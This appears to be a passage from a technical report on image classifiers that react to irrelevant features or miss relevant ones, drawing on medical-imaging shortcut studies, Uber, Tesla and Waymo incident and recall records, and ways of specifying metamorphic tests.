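| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
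|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on the internal test and the worse it did in Indiana. Someone choosing among these five networks by held-out accuracy would pick the one that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia (the 95% interval for 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730), but the pattern holds in both directions.

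This is indirect evidence of over-sensitivity, because where an X-ray was taken is a nuisance factor and the score appears to depend on it. Zech and colleagues did not alter any images, so their study gives no flip rate. Differences in labeling probably explain part of the problem too. The program used to label Mount Sinai's reports marked pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Testing on outside data did not always reveal a problem. Networks trained at only one of the two hospitals did worse at the other, but their losses in Indiana were small enough to be due to chance.

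### COVID-19 models and the letters on the film

The data behind many early COVID-19 classifiers had a stronger version of this flaw. Developers took images of COVID-19 patients from one collection and images of everyone else from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such classifiers to see what the models relied on (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; journal version 2021). According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they had to rebuild them because other groups had published instructions rather than trained networks, and they audited hundreds of variants.

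One dataset was assembled in the usual way, combining 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. The other had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images and looked safer because they all came from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset. On the other dataset, their AUCs were 0.76 and 0.70, so they lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing, and drawing all the images from one region had not prevented this.

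DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the gap, but simpler networks had the same gap. The two datasets also defined COVID-19 differently, and many Valencia patients had a positive laboratory test but perhaps no visible signs in the lungs. The gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted such signs.

The researchers then made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its contribution to the score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters L and R, arrows and the corners of the image. Such a map only suggests a cause, so the researchers tested the effect of the letters by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The networks' output is in log odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of COVID-19.

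| X-ray | Log odds before the swap | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | −13.86 | −0.01 | about 1 in a million | 49.8% |
| Positive | 10.00 | 4.37 | over 99.99% | 98.8% |

As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the letter did, but the reported p-value implies that four raised the negative image's score more than the letter did. They also moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where shoulders tend to appear in the positive collection. This raised the predicted probability from about 0.0013% to 0.8%.

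These are clear cases of over-sensitivity, but none of the three answers changes at a 50% threshold, so a tester who recorded only the flip rate on these images would report zero. The edits also do not test for over-invariance, because nobody removed the signs of disease while keeping the letters in place.

DeGrave and colleagues also conclude that some shortcuts are present at the new hospital too. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets, so part of the 0.70 or 0.76 may also come from shortcuts. A good external result therefore does not prove that a classifier relies on features of the lungs.

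Later work tried to find such flaws in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each check for one type of shortcut. These networks showed that sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three came from the same Valencia project that supplied DeGrave and colleagues with their positive images. The two results are compatible because the networks check only for shortcuts someone has thought of, and DeGrave and colleagues took their negative images from a separate archive. According to Physics World, DeGrave and colleagues advise developers to include both positive and negative cases from every institution in a study.

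### Ink next to a mole

Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, studied a skin-cancer classifier approved as a medical device for the European market. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin. The team photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, drew on the skin with a violet surgical marker, and photographed the same lesions again. This gave them matched pairs with and without the suspected shortcut, without digital editing. They also cropped the marked pictures so that little but the lesion remained.

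| Images | Benign moles wrongly called melanoma (of 107) | Melanomas found (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 17 | 22 |
| Marked | 58 | 23 |
| Marked, then cropped | 3 | 23 |

The classifier changed at least 42 of its 130 answers when ink markings were present, a flip rate of at least 32%. Ink beside a mole does not make it malignant, so these changes show over-sensitivity. The classifier found one more melanoma among the marked images, but this is not evidence of better diagnosis, because the ink raised the scores of benign and malignant lesions alike. Winkler and colleagues suggest that markings were more common on the melanomas in the training images. This is plausible, since doctors tend to mark lesions they intend to remove, but the experiment did not examine the training set.

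The results for the cropped images are harder to interpret. If ink were the only problem, removing it should have brought the false alarms back to 17, but they fell to 3. Something else around the unmarked moles may have raised their scores, or the network may do better when the lesion fills the frame. Cropping removes the surroundings and also enlarges the lesion within the frame, so either change, or both, could explain the drop.

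*Artificial intelligence and skin cancer*, a review by Wei, Tada and colleagues (2024), reports that scale bars and blur, which people easily ignore, also affect these classifiers. The choice of camera matters too. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) trained a four-class system on dermoscopic images and patient details, then tested it on smartphone photographs of lesions. Its macro-F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms and weights every class equally, fell from 74.3% to 54.9%. The AUC held up better, which suggests that the system still ranked lesions fairly well but that its scores no longer had the same meaning as in development. The patients and the mix of diseases also differed between the datasets, so the drop cannot be attributed to the camera alone, and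 the study does not isolate a shortcut. It does show that large losses on outside images are still a problem.

### Chest drains and hidden subgroups

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a public DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH's X-rays. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with published results.

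A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. The team then labeled each pneumothorax case in the test set by whether the patient had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients with a drain made up 80% of the cases, so they dominated the overall AUC, even though they had already been diagnosed and treated. The network performed worse on untreated patients, for whom a missed pneumothorax can be fatal.

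Like the corner marker, the drain can cause both over-sensitivity, where the classifier misses a pneumothorax because there is no drain, and over-invariance, where it still answers "pneumothorax" after the lung has recovered because the drain is still in place. The study compared different patients rather than matched pairs, so it doesn't measure the rate of either failure. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse, which could account for part of the gap. Erasing drains from the X-rays, or adding them, would separate the drain's effect from the effect of these other differences.

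Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification. It occurs when a class contains unlabeled subgroups and a classifier does poorly on some of them, but its average performance doesn't show this. They tried three ways of finding such subgroups.

Listing the subgroups in advance and labeling the test set accordingly exposed weaknesses in a hip-fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.994. The classifier found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so it missed about four of them. This method finds failures only in subgroups that someone has thought to list. Reading through the errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, needs no list, but it depends on the reader noticing a pattern and may overlook rare subgroups.

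In the last method, a clustering program automatically grouped the test images by the network's internal representation, and the researchers compared a group with many errors to one with few. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error group had a drain, against 84% in the low-error group, so anyone looking at the two groups would probably have spotted the difference. The same program failed on X-rays of arms and legs. The network was much better at recognising images with metal implants (AUC 0.98) than those with worn joints (0.76), but the clusters barely separated the two kinds of image.

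Hospitals usually check subgroups defined by the patient's record, such as age, sex or ward. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always follow the categories developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about properties of the image signal, which clinical records do not contain. The paper also warns that clustering may miss failures, because training encourages a network to discard nuisance variation and its representation may not contain the property that causes the errors. That risk is real, but networks often discard less than one would expect. For example, Stojnić and colleagues could recover compression settings from a network's representation.

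### The dispute over race, sex and age

Developers can crop a letter or an ink mark out of an image, but not a patient's age or sex. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can predict a patient's recorded race from medical images. This raised the worry that disease classifiers use race as a shortcut. Researchers have since disputed what the networks detect, whether disease classifiers use it, and whether developers should remove it.

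*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) describes an attempt to predict patients' age, sex and race from ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. They predicted race poorly, and their limited success did not carry over well to other institutions. The experiments suggested that the networks were picking up other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the patient population. According to the paper, others had predicted race accurately from chest X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, so its result casts doubt on race prediction from heart ultrasound but does not refute those findings.

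Even if a network can recover race from an X-ray, a disease classifier need not use it, just as the networks of Jacobsen and colleagues ignored much of the information they encoded. On a pessimistic view, a classifier will use whatever lowers its loss. If one group has the disease label more often in the training data, raising that group's scores lowers the loss, just as raising Mount Sinai's scores did. The classifier would then give more false alarms for healthy members of that group and miss sick members of other groups more often.

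The more cautious reading is that unequal error rates have other possible causes, such as less accurate labels or more advanced disease in one group, and that recovering an attribute from an image proves only that the image contains it. The matched-pair tests that revealed reliance on the letters and the ink cannot show whether a classifier relies on race, because the same patient cannot be photographed twice with a different race. Generated images could be used instead, but they may change more than the attribute being tested.

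Training a classifier to ignore race might help it work at other hospitals if the link between race and disease in its training data reflects one hospital's patients. A similar approach worked for a technical attribute. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) trained a pneumonia classifier to ignore whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. It did better at outside hospitals than a classifier with standard training, and better than earlier methods of handling such confounders.

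One argument against making classifiers ignore demographic attributes is that these attributes are not always nuisances. The heart changes with age and differs between the sexes, so the same measurement can be normal in one patient and a sign of disease in another. A classifier forced to ignore age might also lose evidence of disease that resembles ageing, and so become over-invariant. Equal error rates at the training hospital also don't guarantee equal error rates elsewhere. If developers adjust a classifier until it misses 10% of cases in both men and women, the same classifier will miss a larger share of cases in women at a hospital where women arrive with earlier, fainter disease.

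Testing whether a correction makes a classifier fairer requires data from several places. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much disease classifiers use demographic information and how fair they are, both on data like their training set and on external data. The study covered radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, and included six chest X-ray datasets from around the world. A hospital considering a "debiased" classifier should ask for each group's error rates before and after the correction, measured at hospitals that contributed no training data.

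### Documented errors and inferred harm

The studies of pneumonia, COVID-19, skin markings and chest drains document incorrect scores and answers. None followed patients whose treatment depended on a classifier, so they don't show whether the errors harmed patients. Zech and colleagues simulated a screening programme, and DeGrave and colleagues tested classifiers they had reconstructed. The skin-lesion network was an approved device, but the marked images came from an experiment.

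The inference is stronger for some cases than for others. When Zech and colleagues set the threshold to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases in Indiana, their jointly trained network found 38 of the 39 but also flagged about 2,900 of the 3,768 X-rays without pneumonia. A hospital would notice so many false alarms almost at once and probably switch the system off. A doctor can also see the ink near a mole and wipe it away or discount the network's answer, although a doctor who trusted the network might remove a benign mole.

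A missed pneumothorax is more dangerous than a false alarm because nothing draws attention to it. An emergency department mostly needs to find patients who do not yet have a drain, and the network did worst on these patients. Zech and colleagues had warned about this use in 2018. A test set cannot show how many patients would be harmed, because that depends on whether a radiologist still reads every X-ray and how soon.

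There is some evidence from outside the laboratory on products that patients use themselves. Wei, Tada and colleagues report in a review that SkinVision, a smartphone app certified for sale in Europe, had low sensitivity and specificity for melanoma in a prospective trial. Low sensitivity could delay treatment, because a user whose melanoma the app misses may not see a doctor. They do not trace the app's errors to a shortcut or count any delayed diagnoses. Investigators would need to link the app's answers to later medical records to establish harm, and retest the same lesions under changed conditions to establish an invariance failure.

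## Failures found in automated driving

A crash is easier to trace to a faulty system than a delayed diagnosis, because it happens at a known moment and the car usually records the seconds before it. Two US agencies publish much of the evidence. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and oversees recalls, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents and recommends changes. But image classification is only one part of a driving system, so a car may hit something it classified correctly.

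### From sensor to steering

| Stage | What it produces | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Camera images, radar echoes, laser distance measurements (lidar) | Low sun washes out the picture |
| Classification | The position and class of each object | A pedestrian gets the label "vehicle" |
| Tracking | Each object's movement so far | A person who is walking appears to stand still |
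| Prediction | Where each object will go next | The software expects a loading bus to pull away |
| Planning | The car's own path and speed | The car drives towards a hazard it has detected |
| Remote assistance | A person's answer to a question about the scene | The person reports that flashing lights are off |

The definitions of over-sensitivity and over-invariance apply directly to classification, but later stages can hide a classification error or make it worse. If the software misreads a green light as red in one video frame out of thirty, a tracker that combines frames may correct the error before the car brakes. Companies also divide the work differently, and some use one neural network for several stages, so outsiders often know what a car did but not which stage went wrong.

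### A pedestrian whose class kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the road was dry and had street lighting, and an operator sat in the driver's seat.

The sensors detected the woman in time. The NTSB found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to a passage quoted in *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* (Bus & Motorcoach News). The system's classifications of her alternated between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

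Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting where she would go. Suppose a person walks at 1.4 metres per second. After one second of tracking, the software has recorded 1.4 metres of movement and can predict that she will soon be in the car's lane. If her class then changes, the software has only one position, which is not enough to calculate a speed. It must instead assume how the new class moves, for example that an unknown object stands still or a vehicle keeps to its lane. According to *Blind Spot*, a summary of the crash published by DeepLearning.AI, 1.5 seconds before impact the system planned to swerve around her as if she were not moving. It then reclassified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan.

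At about 44 mph, the car would cover roughly 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. Firm braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 28 metres. The system detected the collision course only about 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was too close to stop but hard braking would still have greatly reduced its speed. Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow gradually.

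The woman's correct class never changed, so the changing labels are a case of over-sensitivity. However, the labels came largely from lidar and radar, so the crash is not evidence about a camera-based classifier alone. The label changes did harm mainly because the tracker discarded her earlier positions. With a tracker that kept them, the system could have calculated that something was moving into its lane even as the label changed from bicycle to vehicle. A flip rate measured on the classifier alone would be the same with either tracker.

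The NTSB (2019) determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it also faulted Uber's safety management. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The company made this estimate after its engineers knew exactly which situation the software had to handle.

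### Which pedestrians detectors miss

The Tempe system detected that something was there, but a camera-based pedestrian detector can also miss a person entirely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight published detectors on 8,311 street images in which they had labeled people's apparent age, gender and skin tone. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and about 7.5 points higher for people with dark skin than for people with light skin. The skin-tone gap was larger in dark or low-contrast images.

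A later version of the paper, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, again found an age gap of about 20 points, as well as significant differences between men and women at night. The age gap is the most consistent of these results, but it does not show that detectors respond to age itself. Children are shorter and so take up fewer pixels at the same distance, and adults who appear equally small might be just as hard to detect. Comparing children and adults of the same height in pixels would help separate the two explanations. The tests used research models, so the figures don't transfer directly to cars on sale.

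The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety came closer to a matched comparison in 2025. It drove three production cars towards a pedestrian dummy in the dark, changing the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. Two of the three cars hit the dummy in most runs, and reflective clothing made them less likely to slow down, although it makes a pedestrian easier for a human driver to see. Clothing doesn't change whether something is a pedestrian, so the braking system as a whole is over-sensitive to it. The test doesn't show whether the cause is the camera's exposure, the detector or the rules for braking.

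### When the camera cannot see

In thick fog or direct sun, a camera may capture too little for any classifier to recognise the car ahead. A safe system then has to detect this and warn the driver in time. Since October 2024, NHTSA has investigated whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) does so. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises, and it relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detector, software meant to recognise poor camera visibility.

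The same glare is a nuisance change for the software in this system that finds vehicles, because it does not alter whether there is a vehicle ahead. That software should keep its answer as long as the image contains enough information. For the degradation detector, glare is a relevant change that should alter its answer, since it affects whether the camera has a clear view.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The missing warnings fit the definition of over-invariance, because the detector's output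 stayed the same when the correct output changed from "clear" to "degraded". The missed vehicles are harder to classify, because the images may have contained too little information, the software may have failed to recognise a visible car, or the tracker may have dropped it. Running the same scenes with and without glare would help distinguish these causes.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. This step typically precedes a recall, and the investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The analysis focuses on whether the system detects degraded vision and alerts the driver with enough time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA was also looking at six more crashes that might be related, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance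 system*.

The count of nine could be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate for poor visibility would also require knowing the distance driven with FSD in fog, glare and dust.

Tesla says that it has improved the system and that the driver remains responsible. It began work on an update to the degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique it calls "direct photon counting" eliminates the loss of vision from glare.

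In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Tesla's website tells drivers that they must actively supervise FSD, but NHTSA asked whether the company's broader public claims were accurate, such as its statement that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It requested the detector's counts of correct warnings, false alarms and missed cases, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training and test data.

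NHTSA also asked Tesla about changes it made to reduce needless braking, and any trade-offs it saw. Raising a warning threshold can easily create such a trade-off. Suppose a detector's score for "degraded" rises from zero by 0.1 every second as a car drives into thickening fog. The detector would warn the driver after five seconds with a threshold of 0.5, and after eight seconds with a threshold of 0.8. The higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but at 30 metres per second the car would travel another 90 metres before the warning. A test that records only whether a warning appeared would score both settings the same, so testers also need to record how many seconds the warning leaves the driver to react.

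Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. When NHTSA requested them, it still described the defect as alleged, and the investigation had not led to a finding or a recall.

### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

Waymo, an Alphabet company, runs driverless taxis. All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. The stop arm takes up only a small part of a camera image, but extending it changes what a car must do.

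On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped briefly at a side street, then turned and drove around a school bus while students were getting off, according to NHTSA's description in The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn't stop for school bus* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation in October, titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), and Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December.

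Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software error that could cause a car stopped or stopping for a school bus to move off while the bus's lights were still flashing. The software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, the car could calculate that it was blocking the school bus and move off to clear the road.

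If this account is right, the fault lay in prediction and planning. A tester who showed the classifier matched images of a bus with its arm folded and extended might have found no missed changes. The error would have appeared only in a test that used the new release and followed the car's behaviour until the bus had finished loading. Earlier releases also had features for priority vehicles, but those features had not caused this behaviour.

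Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, told CBS News that it had recorded 20 incidents by 1 December, including one after the fix (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports at least five incidents after Waymo announced the fix. The totals of 12 and 20 cover different periods, and Waymo counted only citations it attributed to this fault. The incidents that continued after November suggest that the fix was incomplete or that there was more than one cause.

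An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 points to a second cause, human error in remote assistance. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. The software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

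A human made the last error in this incident. Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that cars contact remote staff when their software can't determine how to handle a situation, as School Bus Fleet reported. The car's question therefore suggests that the software had not determined whether the signals were active, but it doesn't show what the car would have done without an answer. The software may have classified the lights correctly, but with a score too low to act on. Poor visibility is an unlikely explanation because the incident happened in daylight and clear weather. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause for this or the other Austin incidents. It was also examining an incident from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

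On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles, to decide whether the recall fixed the problem (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*, 2026). Most of the incidents reported to NHTSA happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The lack of citations is consistent with a later fix that worked, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a count of how often the cars encountered a loading school bus and stayed stopped would be stronger evidence.

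Safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that the failed fixes weaken any future assurance from Waymo that it has solved a problem. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he roughly estimates that the company's record on school-bus violations is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Human drivers also break this law often. School Bus Fleet cites a survey estimate of 39.3 million illegal passes in a year, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin. A fair comparison needs violations per encounter with a loading bus, for Waymo and for human drivers on the same streets, which neither a national total nor a count of citations provides.

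### Slowing down and entering the water

Waymo's recall of 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 involved a clearer example of a wrong response to a hazard the car had probably recognised. According to NHTSA (2026), the software might allow a car to slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. Slowing suggests that the system had detected something. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (HeadTopics, 2026) reports that an empty taxi in San Antonio drove into a flooded stretch of road although the system had identified that the water might be too deep. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so this is weaker evidence than NHTSA's description.

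On this account, the classifier would have given different answers for matched images of the same road, dry and flooded, so its missed-change rate would have been low. The car still failed. It slowed for the water, so it could have passed even a test that checked only whether its behaviour changed. A useful test has to specify the correct action, which here is to stop or turn back before reaching deep water.

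While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps. All affected cars had this interim update by 20 April. The update narrowed the operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as roads and weather, in which a driving system is meant to work. Narrowing the domain can reduce the danger without improving how the software handles water, but only if the company knows in time where the flooding is.

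Another Waymo recall concerned cars that might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue through them at speed. NHTSA described a planned update that would detect when a car is in a construction zone and avoid entering one. This description implies that both detection and planning needed work, but it's unclear whether the cars had missed the signs and cones or had recognised them without concluding that the lane was closed.

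### Safer on average, with gaps

Waymo responds to criticism of individual incidents by citing its overall safety record. In a December 2025 statement to CBS News, it claimed five times fewer injury crashes than human drivers and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. BGR reports these as reductions of 80% and 92%, along with 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury. The system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, so the figures are based on far more driving than a test track could supply. However, Waymo produced the figures itself, and their accuracy depends on comparing its cars with human drivers on similar roads and counting crashes the same way for both.

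Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence of how the cars handle school buses or floods. The violations in Waymo's school-bus recall caused no collisions, so they do not appear in a crash rate. A danger confined to rare situations would also barely affect the average. Suppose human drivers crash at the same rate everywhere, while a driverless car crashes 80% less often on 99.9% of its miles but ten times as often on the remaining 0.1%, near school buses that are loading. Its overall rate is then $0.999 \times 0.2 + 0.001 \times 10 \approx 0.21$ of the human rate, so the company could truthfully report 79% fewer crashes.

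Crash figures for FSD reflect the human driver as well as the software, because the driver supervises it and may correct its mistakes. In its July request, NHTSA quoted Tesla's claim that using FSD "makes it even safer" and asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which is needed to calculate any crash rate. To judge the software's vision alone, an investigator would also need to know how often drivers took over and what the cameras had missed when they did.

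## Deciding which image changes should alter the answer

Before anyone can test a classifier for these failures, someone has to write down how it should respond when an image changes. The work has six steps:

1. State the intended use.
2. List what can vary in the images.
3. Sort each variation into nuisance, relevant, or dependent on degree.
4. Set the range within which the sorting holds.
5. Name the oracle for doubtful cases.
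6. Rank the entries by the hazard a wrong answer would create.

### The conditions the classifier is for

A medical product's intended-use statement names the patients and images it is for. These statements differ even among products that check for the same condition, such as pneumothorax. According to the FDA, the US medical device regulator, SmartChest analyses frontal chest X-rays of patients aged 18 or over, whichever way the beam passed through the chest. EFAI PNXXR is only for back-to-front X-rays of patients aged 22 or over, according to Innolitics' *EFAI ChestSuite XR Pneumothorax Assessment System*, a summary of the product's FDA record. Innolitics' *ClearRead Xray Pneumothorax* lists ClearRead as being for a pneumothorax of 5 mm or larger.

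These details determine what a tester can require of a classifier. Reversing the beam direction is a nuisance change for SmartChest, but it puts an image outside the scope of EFAI PNXXR, so a wrong answer from that product is not an invariance failure. ClearRead's statement doesn't specify whether the answer should change if a pneumothorax shrinks from 8 mm to 3 mm, so the testers have to decide. *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (2025) recommends also stating the decision the answer will support, such as screening or triage, and evaluating on varied scanners and protocols.

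The operational design domain plays the same role for a driving system. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, argues that every AI system should have one, and gives the example of a classifier that detects weld defects in photographs. Experts limited its domain to rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to 5 mm, and specified the acceptable brightness.

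*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through a similar specification for a traffic-sign detector. It describes the roads, weather and light separately from technical image properties such as resolution. Before an image reaches the detector, another program can reject it as too dark or noisy, and the car can switch to a safe fallback. A specification can therefore require the system to give no answer for images outside the stated range.

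### Listing the variations and sorting them

People who list variations from memory may think of fog and forget a dirty lens. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used a published checklist, CV-HAZOP, which divides the vision process into light source, medium, object, observer and algorithm. For each part, the user considers a fixed set of ways that a property, such as the camera's focus, could deviate. Hu and colleagues kept 954 of the 1,470 entries, dropping those that a single altered image can't represent. They tested only eight image changes, each matched to a different entry.

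The same breakdown works for an X-ray, with the X-ray tube as the light source and the detector plate as the observer. Published errors are another source of changes to list. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists common causes of false alarms, including skin folds, rib edges, tubes and gas in the stomach. A skin fold can appear or vanish when a technologist repositions the patient, without any change in the lungs, so this is a nuisance change.

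Blur is harder to classify because its effect depends on the disease. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, 2020) showed ten radiologists the same 720 breast-screening exams, each at one of nine blur levels chosen at random. Blur made it harder for the radiologists to recognise malignant microcalcifications, which are tiny calcium deposits that look like white specks. It had almost no effect on their reading of soft tissue lesions, such as masses, whereas neural networks did worse on both. Moderate blur therefore seems to be a change that should not alter the answer for masses, but it can remove the evidence for microcalcifications. When Makino and colleagues pooled the two types of lesion, the difference between radiologists and networks disappeared. The exams included only 30 malignant soft tissue cases, so a modest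 effect on the radiologists could have gone unnoticed.

A classifier's errors are a poor guide to which image changes should alter the answer. In *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019), a classifier mislabeled 74.6% of car pictures after they were flipped upside down, a position rare among cars in the dataset, even though the correct label was still "car". Whether such errors matter depends on the intended use, and a driving system may well encounter an overturned car.

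### Metamorphic relations

Each sorted entry becomes a metamorphic relation. The idea comes from software testing, where testers often don't know the correct output. *HOMRS* (2021) gives the example of a program that computes sines. A tester may not know the sine of 1.3, but does know that $\sin(x+\pi) = -\sin(x)$. If the program's outputs for $1.3$ and $1.3+\pi$ don't sum to zero, apart from rounding, the program is wrong. *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) says that finding relations that expose faults is one of the method's main difficulties.

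Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, set out relations for models that predict risk from patient records, and these carry over to images. Let $s(x)$ be the score for a disease, $x'$ the changed input and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance:

- **Invariance**, for a nuisance change: $|s(x') - s(x)| < \varepsilon$.
- **Graded**, for a change that makes the disease worse: $s(x') \geq s(x) - \varepsilon$.

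A graded relation limits the direction in which a score may change, such as "a larger lesion should not lower the score". Wu and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.01 for such relations, so a score of 0.70 may fall to 0.69 but not to 0.68. A classifier whose score never changes also passes, so a graded relation cannot expose over-invariance. Detecting over-invariance requires a relation that specifies a new answer. For example, the classifier must output "no lesion" once the lesion is removed.

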